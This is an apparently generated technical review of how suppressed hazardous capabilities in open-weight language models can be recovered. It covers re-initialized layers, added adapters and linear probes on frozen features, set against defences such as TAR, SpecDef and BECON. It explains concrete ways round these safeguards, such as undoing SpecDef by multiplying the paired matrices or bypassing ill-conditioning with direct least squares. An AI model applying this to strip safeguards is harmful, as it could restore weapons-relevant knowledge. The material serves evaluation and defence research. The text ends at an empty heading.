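# Layer re-initialization, added modules and training on frozen features to recover suppressed capabilities

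## Open weights, suppressed capabilities and three ways to train around a defence

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, the developer may suppress a capability it considers hazardous, such as expert knowledge of how to alter a virus, and may also try to make the model hard to train further. People who have the weights can try to recover the capability by retraining every parameter, and most published defences try to withstand this. But they can also leave most of the model unchanged and reset a few layers to random values, attach new parts, or train a small function that takes the model's internal activity as input. Engineers routinely use all of these methods for harmless purposes. The methods matter for safety because a defence may block training without removing the suppressed knowledge.

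### How a network learns

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, called weights, and then applies a simple fixed function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. If z₀ is the input to the network, layer i computes zᵢ = φ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁), where Wᵢ is the weight matrix and φ is the fixed function. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score for every token that could come next.

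Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the change in the loss that a small rise in that weight would cause. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the rate is too low, the weights barely change, but if it is too high, they overshoot the loss's minimum and training may diverge, meaning that the loss climbs until the model produces nonsense. The highest safe rate depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the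 textbook result that if L is the upper limit on that rate of change, the best learning rate for plain gradient descent is 1/L. A loss with a hundred times the curvature therefore needs a learning rate a hundred times lower.

Developers pretrain a language model once, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen dataset, and full fine-tuning updates all of the weights. Fine-tuning takes little compute because the pretrained weights are already close to good values for most new tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their longest fine-tuning attack used 300 million tokens, or about one for every 1,800 pretraining tokens.

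### What changes when the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are open. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can edit them. The developer also can't recall copies already in circulation.

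A threat model states what an attacker has access to, what they want and what resources they have. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives one that most later work resembles. The defender moves first and only once, by releasing a model with a safeguard applied. The attacker has unrestricted access to the weights and tries to minimise a safety metric within a limited compute budget. That budget must stay well below the compute used for pretraining, since anyone with a significant fraction of that compute could train their own model without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who can train from scratch or distil the model, which means training a second model to imitate it. These exclusions are reasonable because no defence inside the weights could stop such attackers.

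Within the budget, however, the weight holder can try again, which is a large advantage. Qi and colleagues reran three fine-tuning attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues' method had reportedly withstood fully or partly. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. For each attack, the best run recovered most of the suppressed accuracy. An average over attacks is a poor measure of security if the attacker can keep the best result.

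Qi and colleagues also compare claims about durable safeguards to the certification of safes. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes, but it does not cover other tools. The comparison fits because researchers have mostly tested published defences against one family of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues restrict their threat model to fine-tuning, and most of the attacks in their evaluation are fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, optimizers and batch sizes.

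### Refusing, unlearning and resisting training

Developers use the word "safeguard" for several different interventions. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. Nobody expects this to remove knowledge, since the model can still produce the answer and has only learned not to. Qi and colleagues note that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove the refusals, as can pruning, which deletes selected neurons or components of the weights.

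Unlearning goes further by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. It usually requires a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. But they state that their method does not prevent relearning in open models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) conclude more generally that further fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning done after pretraining.

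Training resistance is meant to address that weakness by making further training slow, unstable or useless. Glarou and Jaggi define tamper resistance as how well the effect of unlearning persists under adversarial fine-tuning, or equivalently, how hard it is to recover the suppressed capability. Both definitions concern the effort needed for recovery, so a highly tamper-resistant model may still contain the knowledge.

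Rosati and colleagues propose a defence called spectral deformation (SpecDef). A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input along different directions. The matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these by a large factor, which gives W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, and inserts an extra layer C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ directly after it. Since CW′ = W, the two layers together compute the same function as the original layer. But the curvature of the loss is now far greater, so training diverges at learning rates that used to work.

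The measurements are consistent with the algebra. Rosati and colleagues took an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone unlearning and fine-tuned it on hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, it passed 60% accuracy after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, training diverged at all five learning rates tested, typically by the tenth step. Yet in a separate check, even a factor of one billion did not change accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions. If a developer applied only SpecDef, to a model that had never undergone unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning would ruin the model, but as released it would keep all of its hazardous knowledge and answer every question as before.

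By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dual-use biology from the training data before pretraining. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, presumably because there was little to recover. Fine-tuning alone is not enough to distinguish such a model from one whose knowledge is intact behind a numerical obstacle, so another way of examining the model's internals is needed.

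### A head on top of features

It helps to cut the network in two. Write the model as

f(x) = h(g(x))

where x is the input, g is the stack of earlier layers and h is the head, the final layer or layers. The activations g(x) are the features. The head turns them into scores, either for the next token or, in a classifier, for a set of categories. The position of the cut is a matter of choice: one may put only the last matrix in h, or half the network.

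If a defended model fails to answer a question, either its features no longer contain the answer, or they contain it but the head does not use it. Training a new component on top of g can at least partly distinguish these cases, which observing f alone cannot do. The attacks differ in which weights the attacker keeps.

| Attack | Kept from the released model | Reset to random values | New weights | Resulting function |
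|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-initialized layers | g | h, or its last layers | none | h̃(g(x)), where h̃ has the shape of h and a random start |
| Added modules | g and h, both frozen | none | an adapter, side network or learned input a | in a simple case, h(g(x) + a(x)) |
| Readout on frozen features | g, frozen; the attacker discards h | none | a small function r | r(g(x)) |

"Frozen" weights are not updated during training. An attacker who re-initializes layers can either freeze g or train it along with the new head, but if g is trained, any obstacle to training within it can affect the attack again. A network with a re-trained head or an adapter can still write text, while a readout usually just picks one answer from a fixed list. A readout can therefore show that knowledge is present without giving anyone a usable assistant.

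These methods might get past a defence that defeats full fine-tuning, and the reason is clearest for the readout. While g stays frozen, the gradient for r depends on the features and on r itself, not on the weights that produced the features. If a defence alters the weights inside g but leaves g(x) the same, as SpecDef does at every layer beyond its compensating one, training the readout is exactly the same problem as on the undefended model. The same holds for a reset head on a frozen g. Added modules are a less clear case, since their gradient must pass back through any layers between the module and the output, and much depends on where the attacker puts them.

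A new component cannot extract information that g(x) does not contain, which favours the defender. If unlearning has really scrambled the features for hazardous topics, an attacker who resets the head gains only what the new weights learn from the attacker's own training examples.

These attacks are all standard transfer learning, the practice of reusing a network trained for one task on another, so a defender cannot assume that whoever holds the weights is unaware of them. To recognize plant diseases from photographs, for example, people typically take a network trained on everyday images and replace the last layer, which scores the old categories, with a new one that they train. If they have few labelled photographs, they may freeze everything else and fit only a linear readout, also known as a linear probe. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on their own unlearned models as a check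 and found accuracy only slightly above guessing. Adapters are just as common for language models. The best known is LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices alongside a large frozen one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes both LoRA and full fine-tuning in its set of tampering attacks.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

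Most of the experiments need a way to measure dangerous knowledge that researchers can share without spreading that knowledge. The usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark of Li and colleagues, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In the standard procedure, the evaluator gives the model the question and options, compares its scores for A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest-scoring letter as its answer. The first version had 4,157 questions. Later users, including Tamirisa and colleagues, work with 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, divides these into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

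The public questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues asked experts for questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed items that the experts flagged as sensitive. They then used 122 of the removed biology questions to test the proxy. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public score tracks knowledge more dangerous than the public questions cover.

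On four-option questions, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score about k + (1 − k)/4, so 40% accuracy corresponds to knowing a fifth of the answers. Over 1,273 questions, the score of a model that only guesses has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so a difference between 24% and 26% could easily be chance. The options also sometimes give the answer away, so O'Brien and colleagues built a more robust subset of the biology questions.

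Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. They are more confident about low scores, which they take to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but this claim is the weaker of the two. Qi and colleagues tested an early release of the defended model from Tamirisa and colleagues, which scored at the level of guessing in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another model pick out the answer from its free-form reply, accuracy rose above 45% without any training. A later release did not show the effect, but the early one shows that a model can fail WMDP while knowing a good part of the material.

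For most unlearning methods, a simple attack is enough to show this. Che and colleagues applied eight of them to a Llama model that scored 70% on the biology questions, which lowered its score to between 24% and 32%. After the most effective tampering attack, seven of the eight models were back at 57% to 71%. The exception, trained with the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, reached only 36%, but it had also lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. The harder cases are defended models, such as that one or those with SpecDef, where a given attempt to train every weight stalls or diverges. For these models, the question is how often a new component can still recover the knowledge when full fine-tuning fails.

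## What defences against fine-tuning constrain and what they leave free

Researchers mostly use one of two methods to try to make fine-tuning fail. The first is to simulate attackers while training the model and adjust its weights until the simulated attacks stop working. The second is to keep the model's behaviour the same but change its weights so that gradient descent becomes slow or unstable. Both methods act on a particular training process, so an attacker who trains something else may avoid the defence entirely.

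### Training against simulated attackers

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, wanted fine-tuning a released model for a forbidden task to cost at least as much as training a new model from scratch. They worked with classifiers and with diffusion models, which generate images. Let s be a fine-tuning strategy, meaning a procedure that starts from the released weights θ and ends at new weights s(θ), and let S be a set of such strategies. The developer looks for the θ that minimises

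−E[ℓᵣ(s(θ))] + μℓₒ(θ)

where ℓᵣ is the loss on the restricted task, ℓₒ is the loss on the original task, μ sets the balance between them, and E is the average over the strategies in S. Because of the minus sign, a lower value means a higher loss for the attacker after fine-tuning.

Nobody can compute the first term exactly, since every s is itself a long optimization. Deng and colleagues approximate it with a technique from meta-learning, which trains a model based on how it will respond to later training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on restricted data for a limited number of rounds (50 in their experiments), measure the copy's error as it trains, and update the original weights to raise that error. They alternate periods of this with ordinary training on the original task. The usual classification loss is poorly suited to being maximised because its gradient does not shrink as the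 model gets worse, so they replace it with losses whose gradients do.

Their threat model allows the adversary any strategy, but a simulation can test only particular ones. Their simulated attacker starts from either the complete pretrained model or the pretrained model with its final layer reset, then updates every weight with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. To justify training the whole model, they cite earlier work which found that this gives better results than training only a few layers. That work studied ordinary models, however, and training only a few layers may well give better results once a defence has made whole-model training difficult.

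The objective does not include the loss after a strategy s′ outside S, such as fitting a readout with the rest of the model frozen. Two models with equal losses under every strategy in S therefore score the same, even if s′ fails on one and succeeds on the other. Resistance may still carry over to s′, particularly if s′ resembles the simulated strategies, but this has to be tested. Deng and colleagues report resistance to three fine-tuning methods and five optimizers, a wider range than they simulated.

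Averaging the attacker's loss over the strategies in S is a weakness even when the attacker is limited to S, because the attacker can choose the strategy that works best. If nine strategies leave the attacker with a loss of 10 and a tenth leaves a loss of 0.1, the average is 9.01, which is better for the defender's objective than a loss of 9 under all ten.

Tamirisa and colleagues brought the same idea to language models with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which does not need to resist tampering. Then the second phase begins. At each step the program samples several attacks from a training set of attacks, runs each for some steps of fine-tuning, and computes a tamper-resistance loss at the weights where the attack ended. In the notation used above, the objective is to minimise

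λ₁E[ℓₜ(s(θ))] + λ₂ℓₖ(θ)

where ℓₜ is the tamper-resistance loss, ℓₖ is a loss that preserves general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. To improve θ exactly, one would have to work out how a small change in the released weights alters the whole course of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by writing s(θ) = θ + δ and treating the displacement δ as a constant. The gradient they find at the attacked weights then applies directly to the released ones.

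Their choice of ℓₜ made a large difference. When they maximised the attacker's own loss, it exploded for the first few steps of fine-tuning and then came back down, so the attacker only had to keep training. A loss that rewards high entropy, where the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better. Over 750 steps of defence training, it eventually held the simulated attacker back throughout fine-tuning.

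The term ℓₖ combines the normal language-modelling loss with the squared distance between the model's hidden activations and those of the model before tamper-resistance training, but only on text from the retain set. TAR therefore constrains the features for harmless text and leaves them free to change for hazardous text. Researchers have to measure whether the frozen features of a TAR model still contain hazardous knowledge, because this cannot be derived from the training objective. The attacks in the training set are all supervised fine-tuning runs, so training a readout on frozen features lies outside S here too.

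### Making gradient descent unstable

SpecDef involves no simulated attacker. Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result on how many steps gradient descent needs before the gradient shrinks to a size ε. The guarantee requires about

(L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε²

steps, where L is the upper limit on curvature and ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants. A defender could try to lengthen the distance, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. Trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum is another idea, and Rosati and colleagues reject it because such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. They therefore raise L.

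Section 1 gave the construction. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ by a factor α, which turns W into W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, and a compensating layer C directly after it cancels the change. This works because UᵀU is the identity:

CW′ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹UᵀUΣ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W

In their language-model experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The operation takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

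An example with two activations shows why training then goes wrong. Let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, and multiply its first singular value by 1,000. Then W′ has 1,000 and 1 on its diagonal, C has 0.001 and 1, and an input (z₁, z₂) still comes out as (z₁, z₂). Suppose a training step raises the top-left entry of C by 0.001. The first output doubles from z₁ to 2z₁. The same change to W in the original network would have changed that output by 0.1 per cent. With a squared loss, curvature grows with the square of this sensitivity, so it is a million times larger in that direction and the largest stable learning rate is a million times smaller.

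Rosati and colleagues prove a more general version for deep networks. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose largest singular value measures the steepest curvature. That value is at least the product of the top singular value of W′, the corresponding values for the neighbouring parts of the network, and two factors between 0 and 1 that measure how well their directions line up. If the directions line up badly, the bound is weak, so the developer may have to alter more layers or more singular values.

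The factor α also has to be large enough. Language models learn almost nothing below a certain learning rate, and SpecDef works by pushing the highest stable rate down towards that minimum. A moderate α can instead speed up training, because larger gradients make the model learn faster as long as the steps do not diverge. With the Muon optimizer, an unlearned model took 316 steps on average to pass 60% on hazardous biology at one learning rate, but only 140 with α = 1,000, although the second figure varied widely between runs. The α needed also depends on the task. With AdamW, the optimizer Rosati and colleagues used in most of their experiments, an α of 10,000 made every run on hazardous biology diverge. When they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests, some runs still succeeded at 10,000, but all diverged at one million.

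### Why the frozen features do not change

In Section 1, each layer was written as zᵢ = φ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁). Suppose SpecDef alters layer i, and the original and altered networks are given the same input. The layers before i have the same weights, so their activations agree. Inside the altered pair, W′ produces u = W′zᵢ₋₁, and C then turns u into Cu = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁, which is what the original layer fed into φ. So zᵢ agrees too, and every later layer has its old weights and its old input. If the developer alters five layers, the same argument applies to each in turn.

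The only new activations in the network are the vectors u, one inside each pair. All other activations are the same as before, apart from rounding error, so the defence has no effect on an attacker who freezes the network and trains a readout on them.

This conclusion is an inference from the identity CW′ = W. Rosati and colleagues prove that the network's outputs stay the same, and their main experiments attack it with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The inference also depends on SpecDef compensating for each change in the very next layer, which is why so little changes. A defence that changed a layer near the input and compensated only near the output could rearrange many hidden layers and still preserve every output.

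The argument also covers some added modules. Suppose someone freezes all the released weights, including W′ and C, and attaches a small trainable network that adds its output to the activations somewhere outside the altered pairs. Each frozen pair acts as the old layer did, so the final output depends on the module's weights exactly as it did before SpecDef. The gradient passes backwards through both C and W′, whose product is still W. But if an adapter modifies C itself by adding a small matrix D, the output changes by DW′z, and W′ magnifies this change by up to α in the stretched directions. Rosati and colleagues found that LoRA training of the 20-billion-parameter model diverged at α = 10,000, as one would expect if some of the adapters sat on altered or inserted layers.

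### A readout with one very large feature

The features do look different at u. In the two-by-two example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then u₁ = 1,000z₁ has variance 1,000,000, and u₂ = z₂ has variance 1. Suppose someone then freezes both features and fits a linear readout w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ to a target y, using gradient descent on half the mean squared error.

Write e₁ and e₂ for the distances of the two weights from their best values. Since the features are uncorrelated, each weight has its own update:

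e₁ ← (1 − 1,000,000η)e₁

e₂ ← (1 − η)e₂

The first error grows without limit if the learning rate η exceeds 0.000002. A learning rate of 0.000001 removes the first error in a single step, but it multiplies the second error by 0.999999 at each step, so halving that error takes ln 2 / 0.000001 steps, or about 693,000.

The features still contain the same information, however. The attacker can divide u₁ by 1,000, after which both features have variance 1 and a learning rate of 1 removes both errors in one step. This leaves the set of possible readouts unchanged, because multiplying w₁ by 1,000 cancels the division. For squared loss, the attacker can also skip gradient descent, and with it the choice of learning rate, by solving the linear equations E[uuᵀ]w = E[uy] for the best weights. For the original features, these are w₁ = E[u₁y]/1,000,000 and w₂ = E[u₂y]. Ordinary regression software does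 this for thousands of correlated features, although at very large ratios the attacker has to take some care over rounding error.

The delay of 693,000 steps therefore comes from using plain gradient descent on these features. Full fine-tuning of a deep network has no such shortcut, because its loss is not quadratic and no one can solve for billions of weights at once. A numerical obstacle can thus seriously hinder full fine-tuning but be trivial for someone who only fits a readout.

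### Immunizing a model against linear probes

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study a defence designed for this very situation. Their attacker freezes the released features and trains a linear probe on them by gradient descent. The measure of difficulty is the condition number κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, which is 1,000,000 in the example above. If wₜ is the probe after t steps and w\* the best probe, then under suitable assumptions

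‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

A model counts as immunized if it still does the original task well and if κ, compared with its value on the raw data, is much larger for the harmful task and no larger for the original task.

The theory covers features that are a linear function of the input, x ↦ xᵀF for a square matrix F. The Hessian for the probe is proportional to FᵀKF, where K = XᵀX and X is the table of training inputs. Each task has its own K, but all tasks share F. The developer trains F with two penalties, one that raises the Hessian's condition number κ for the harmful data and one that lowers it for the original data. No F can do both if the two datasets have the same directions of greatest variation in the same order.

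Zheng and colleagues tested their defence on house-price data, with predicting lot area as the permitted task and predicting sale price as the "harmful" one. They raised the harmful task's condition number 19-fold and cut the permitted task's to about a twentieth of its value. To show the effect on training, they let the attacker use the best possible step length at every iteration, so the slower convergence was not due to a badly chosen learning rate. They also tried all 90 ordered pairs of a permitted and a forbidden handwritten digit and succeeded on every pair by their own measure.

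They then tested deep image networks, where the theory no longer strictly applies. The forbidden tasks were recognizing car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, the harmful condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 for cars and 3.3 for countries, while accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0%, respectively. For a vision transformer, the factors were 7.9 and 20.9, and accuracy on the original task rose slightly.

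These are modest obstacles. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, so a factor of 20 means about 20 times as many steps in a form of training that takes very little compute. A more basic problem is that the linear models keep all of the information needed for the harmful task. Zheng and colleagues note that an invertible F does not reduce performance on the original task, because a new readout can compensate for it. The same holds for the harmful task. If w is the best probe on the raw inputs, F⁻¹w gives identical predictions on the immunized features, and an attacker who solves the least-squares problem directly will find it. This does not contradict their results, because their definition of immunization specifies gradient descent. Whether the deep networks also keep all of this information would have to be tested, since training may have removed some of it.

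Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, raise a different objection. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so training can be fast even when that limit falls slowly. In the readout on u₁ and u₂, for example, if the target depends only on u₁ and the second weight starts at its correct value of zero, gradient descent finishes in one step, even with a condition number of a million. They conclude that the defender must also make the gradient on the harmful task small, so that the loss is nearly flat around the released weights. A step of short length ρ straight downhill lowers the loss by about ρ‖∇ℓ‖, and their method, BECON, trains the model to keep this drop small while also raising an estimate of κ.

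BECON combines two defences, raising the condition number of the loss curvature and flattening the gradient. Each was tested separately on Llama-2-7B against fine-tuning on mathematics problems with one-fifth harmful examples mixed in. Without a special defence, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful after the attack. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the gradient alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. Both quantities describe the loss near the released weights. An attacker who resets a layer starts from a different point, where the loss may not be flat, but only an experiment could show how far BECON's protection extends.

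### How often full fine-tuning really fails

New components matter most where full fine-tuning fails, which is less common than claims for individual defences suggest. Rosati and colleagues took models protected by ten earlier defences, mostly eight-billion-parameter Llama models, fine-tuned them on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. They tried up to five learning rates on each model, with three random seeds, and stopped a run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps. The table gives a selection of the results. RepNoise trains a model's activations on harmful text to resemble noise, and ELM is another unlearning method.

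| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after training at the lowest rate tested | Fewest steps to pass 60% at any rate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10 |
| Unlearning method of Li and colleagues | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data (O'Brien and colleagues) | 40.8% | 47.6% | 126 |
| ELM, then SpecDef with α = 10,000 | 20.4% | training diverged | never, training diverged at all five rates |

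An evaluator's conclusion would depend on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defences tested there kept average accuracy below 60% for all 510 steps, and accuracy on the TAR model barely changed. At the rate two settings higher, all nine models passed 60% within 90 steps on average. TAR substantially delayed the attack but did not stop it, making the attacker's best run more than six times as long as on the undefended model.

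The models trained on filtered data should have had little hazardous knowledge to recover, yet they also passed 60% at one rate. Some of the gain in every row presumably comes from what the models learned from the training questions, so the step counts measure how soon the attacker has a capable model, not how much suppressed knowledge remained.

Qi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in their case studies of TAR and RepNoise. Their attacks on TAR, described in Section 1, used existing techniques and required only more runs with different random seeds. Rosati and colleagues followed one of the recommendations from Qi and colleagues and reshuffled the training data for every seed.

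More recent defences have not done much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained protected versions of Llama-2-7B on only harmful instructions. After five passes through the data, the share of harmful answers was 42.6% with TAR, 13.0% with RepNoise and 1.0% with BECON. After 100 passes, it was between 52% and 56% for all three. Raising the learning rate also closed the gap, and Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

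Another test measured relearning of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on 60 examples brought a model to 63% accuracy after a standard unlearning method, but only to 36% when BECON was added to that method. BECON therefore reduced relearning considerably, though accuracy still rose well above the 26% at which both models started.

SpecDef is the exception in these comparisons, at least against an attacker who leaves the altered layers as they are. Since CW′ = W, anyone who multiplies the two matrices of an altered pair together gets the original layer back. Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had never undergone unlearning. The original model clearly had the knowledge, since it answered 51% of the held-out questions correctly before any attack. Even so, with α = 10,000, full fine-tuning diverged in every run at all five learning rates, just as it had on the unlearned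 model.

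## Reading suppressed knowledge from frozen activations

A model protected with SpecDef alone still answers questions, so its knowledge is easy to see. After unlearning, a model no longer answers them, and the method of looking for the knowledge that takes the least compute is training a linear probe on the frozen features. For a model with seven billion parameters, such a probe typically has only about four thousand weights.

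### Building a probe

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a defended model can still tell right answers from wrong ones on some topic. The evaluator collects questions with known answers and splits them into a training set and a test set. Each text sᵢ pairs a question with one candidate answer, and its label yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The evaluator next chooses a layer and a token position, usually the last token. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. The evaluator then runs the model once on each text and stores the activations hᵢ from that layer and position.

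The probe turns these into a probability that the answer is right, pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b). Here w has one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

over w and b, where N is the number of training texts. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the method in this form, for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The first term is the ordinary loss of logistic regression. The second, called regularization, penalises large weights, and the evaluator sets its strength α by checking accuracy on a third set of examples.

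The probe needs regularization and held-out questions because it has so many weights. With 1,000 training texts and 4,096 activations for each, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Only its accuracy on the held-out questions therefore shows whether it has found something general.

The gradient of this loss with respect to w is

(1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ + 2αw

This expression depends on the released model only through the stored activations hᵢ, so someone could delete the model after collecting them and still train the probe. The probe's loss is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum.

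### Applying the model's own output matrix early

A method known as the logit lens needs no training at all. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running sum, and an output matrix W_U converts the final sum into a score for every token. The intermediate sums have the same length as the final one, so W_U can act on them too. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on unlearning, writes the top-scoring token at layer ℓ as

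t̂ = argmaxᵥ [W_U φ(h_ℓ)]ᵥ

where φ is the model's final normalization, which rescales the activations, and v runs over the vocabulary. For a WMDP question, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applies this to the last token at every layer and takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest score. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also applies the lens inside each layer, separately to the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts.

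The lens has no trainable weights, so it can't learn answers from the evaluator's questions, and a high score is good evidence that the answers came from the model. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the lens detects only information in the directions the output matrix uses, while a probe can detect information in any linear direction. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's normal output and so reveals nothing new.

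*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the lens to compare unlearning at different depths of a multilingual model. Recall of the forget set under the lens stayed close to its earlier level after unlearning at layer 30, but fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi after unlearning at layers 9 and 16. The paper treats the low figures as confirmation that the knowledge has left the model's internal representations, but they show only that the output matrix no longer decodes it. The layer-30 result is more secure because the answers were still readable. *FALCON* (2025) also reports lens scores near the unlearned baseline for its own method on a six-billion-parameter model, and these scores have the same limitation.

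TULIP uses the lens to compute its unlearning loss at the layer from which the target word remains the top prediction. A low lens score for a model trained this way partly reflects what the training optimised, so an evaluator would need a separate test, such as a trained probe.

### Probes on models trained to forget

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed a model called Who's Harry Potter. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Harry Potter text in which generic terms replaced names and other details specific to the books. To measure success, they had GPT-4 grade how much familiarity with the books the model's continuations showed. The model scored 77% lower than Llama-2-7B-Chat.

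Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions, each with two answers. The easy version had implausible wrong answers, and the hard version had plausible ones related to the books. They trained one linear probe per layer on the last token, for both the original and the unlearned model. The probes were equally accurate on both models for easy questions, but less accurate on the unlearned model for hard ones, by a noticeable but fairly small margin. In all cases, the probes were more accurate than the original Llama model's own answers.

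They also tried contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe without labels. It looks for a direction along which two contradictory statements get opposite truth values, and uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". On easy questions it again worked about equally well on both models, although it failed at some layers of the unlearned model. On hard questions it barely matched the models' own answers.

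These results are limited evidence about suppressed knowledge, because the unlearned model could still do much of the trivia task without a probe. It did only slightly worse than the original model on the two-option questions, and slightly better on short written answers. The unlearning had trained it not to write Harry Potter vocabulary, and answering "A" or "B" requires none. The probes therefore confirmed knowledge that a different kind of question had already revealed. The easy questions are also a doubtful test of knowledge, since a probe may succeed on them by detecting which answer sounds implausible.

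Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, included cases where the model's outputs did become useless. They turned 21 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), into choices between two answers. For each task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 1,000 correctly answered examples, then trained it further on the same examples with randomly chosen answers. Perfect forgetting would reduce accuracy on new questions to 50%.

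The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the task. The model still answered 86% of easy science questions and 69% of questions about physical common sense correctly, but on entailment it gave uninformative answers to both new questions and those used in training. Zhang and colleagues then trained a regularized probe on the fifth-to-last layer of each of three models to classify question-answer pairs as right or wrong. The three were the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and the model trained on random answers. Probe accuracy was largely the same for all three, even on tasks where the outputs of the model trained on random answers were no better than chance.

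This is stronger evidence than the Harry Potter result because here the probe succeeded where the model failed. It shows that training on random answers left the relevant features mostly intact, but not that the model had already worked out each answer. A probe trained on labelled entailment examples might learn part of the skill from general features of the sentences. Control experiments can distinguish between these possibilities.

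### Why features outlast behaviour

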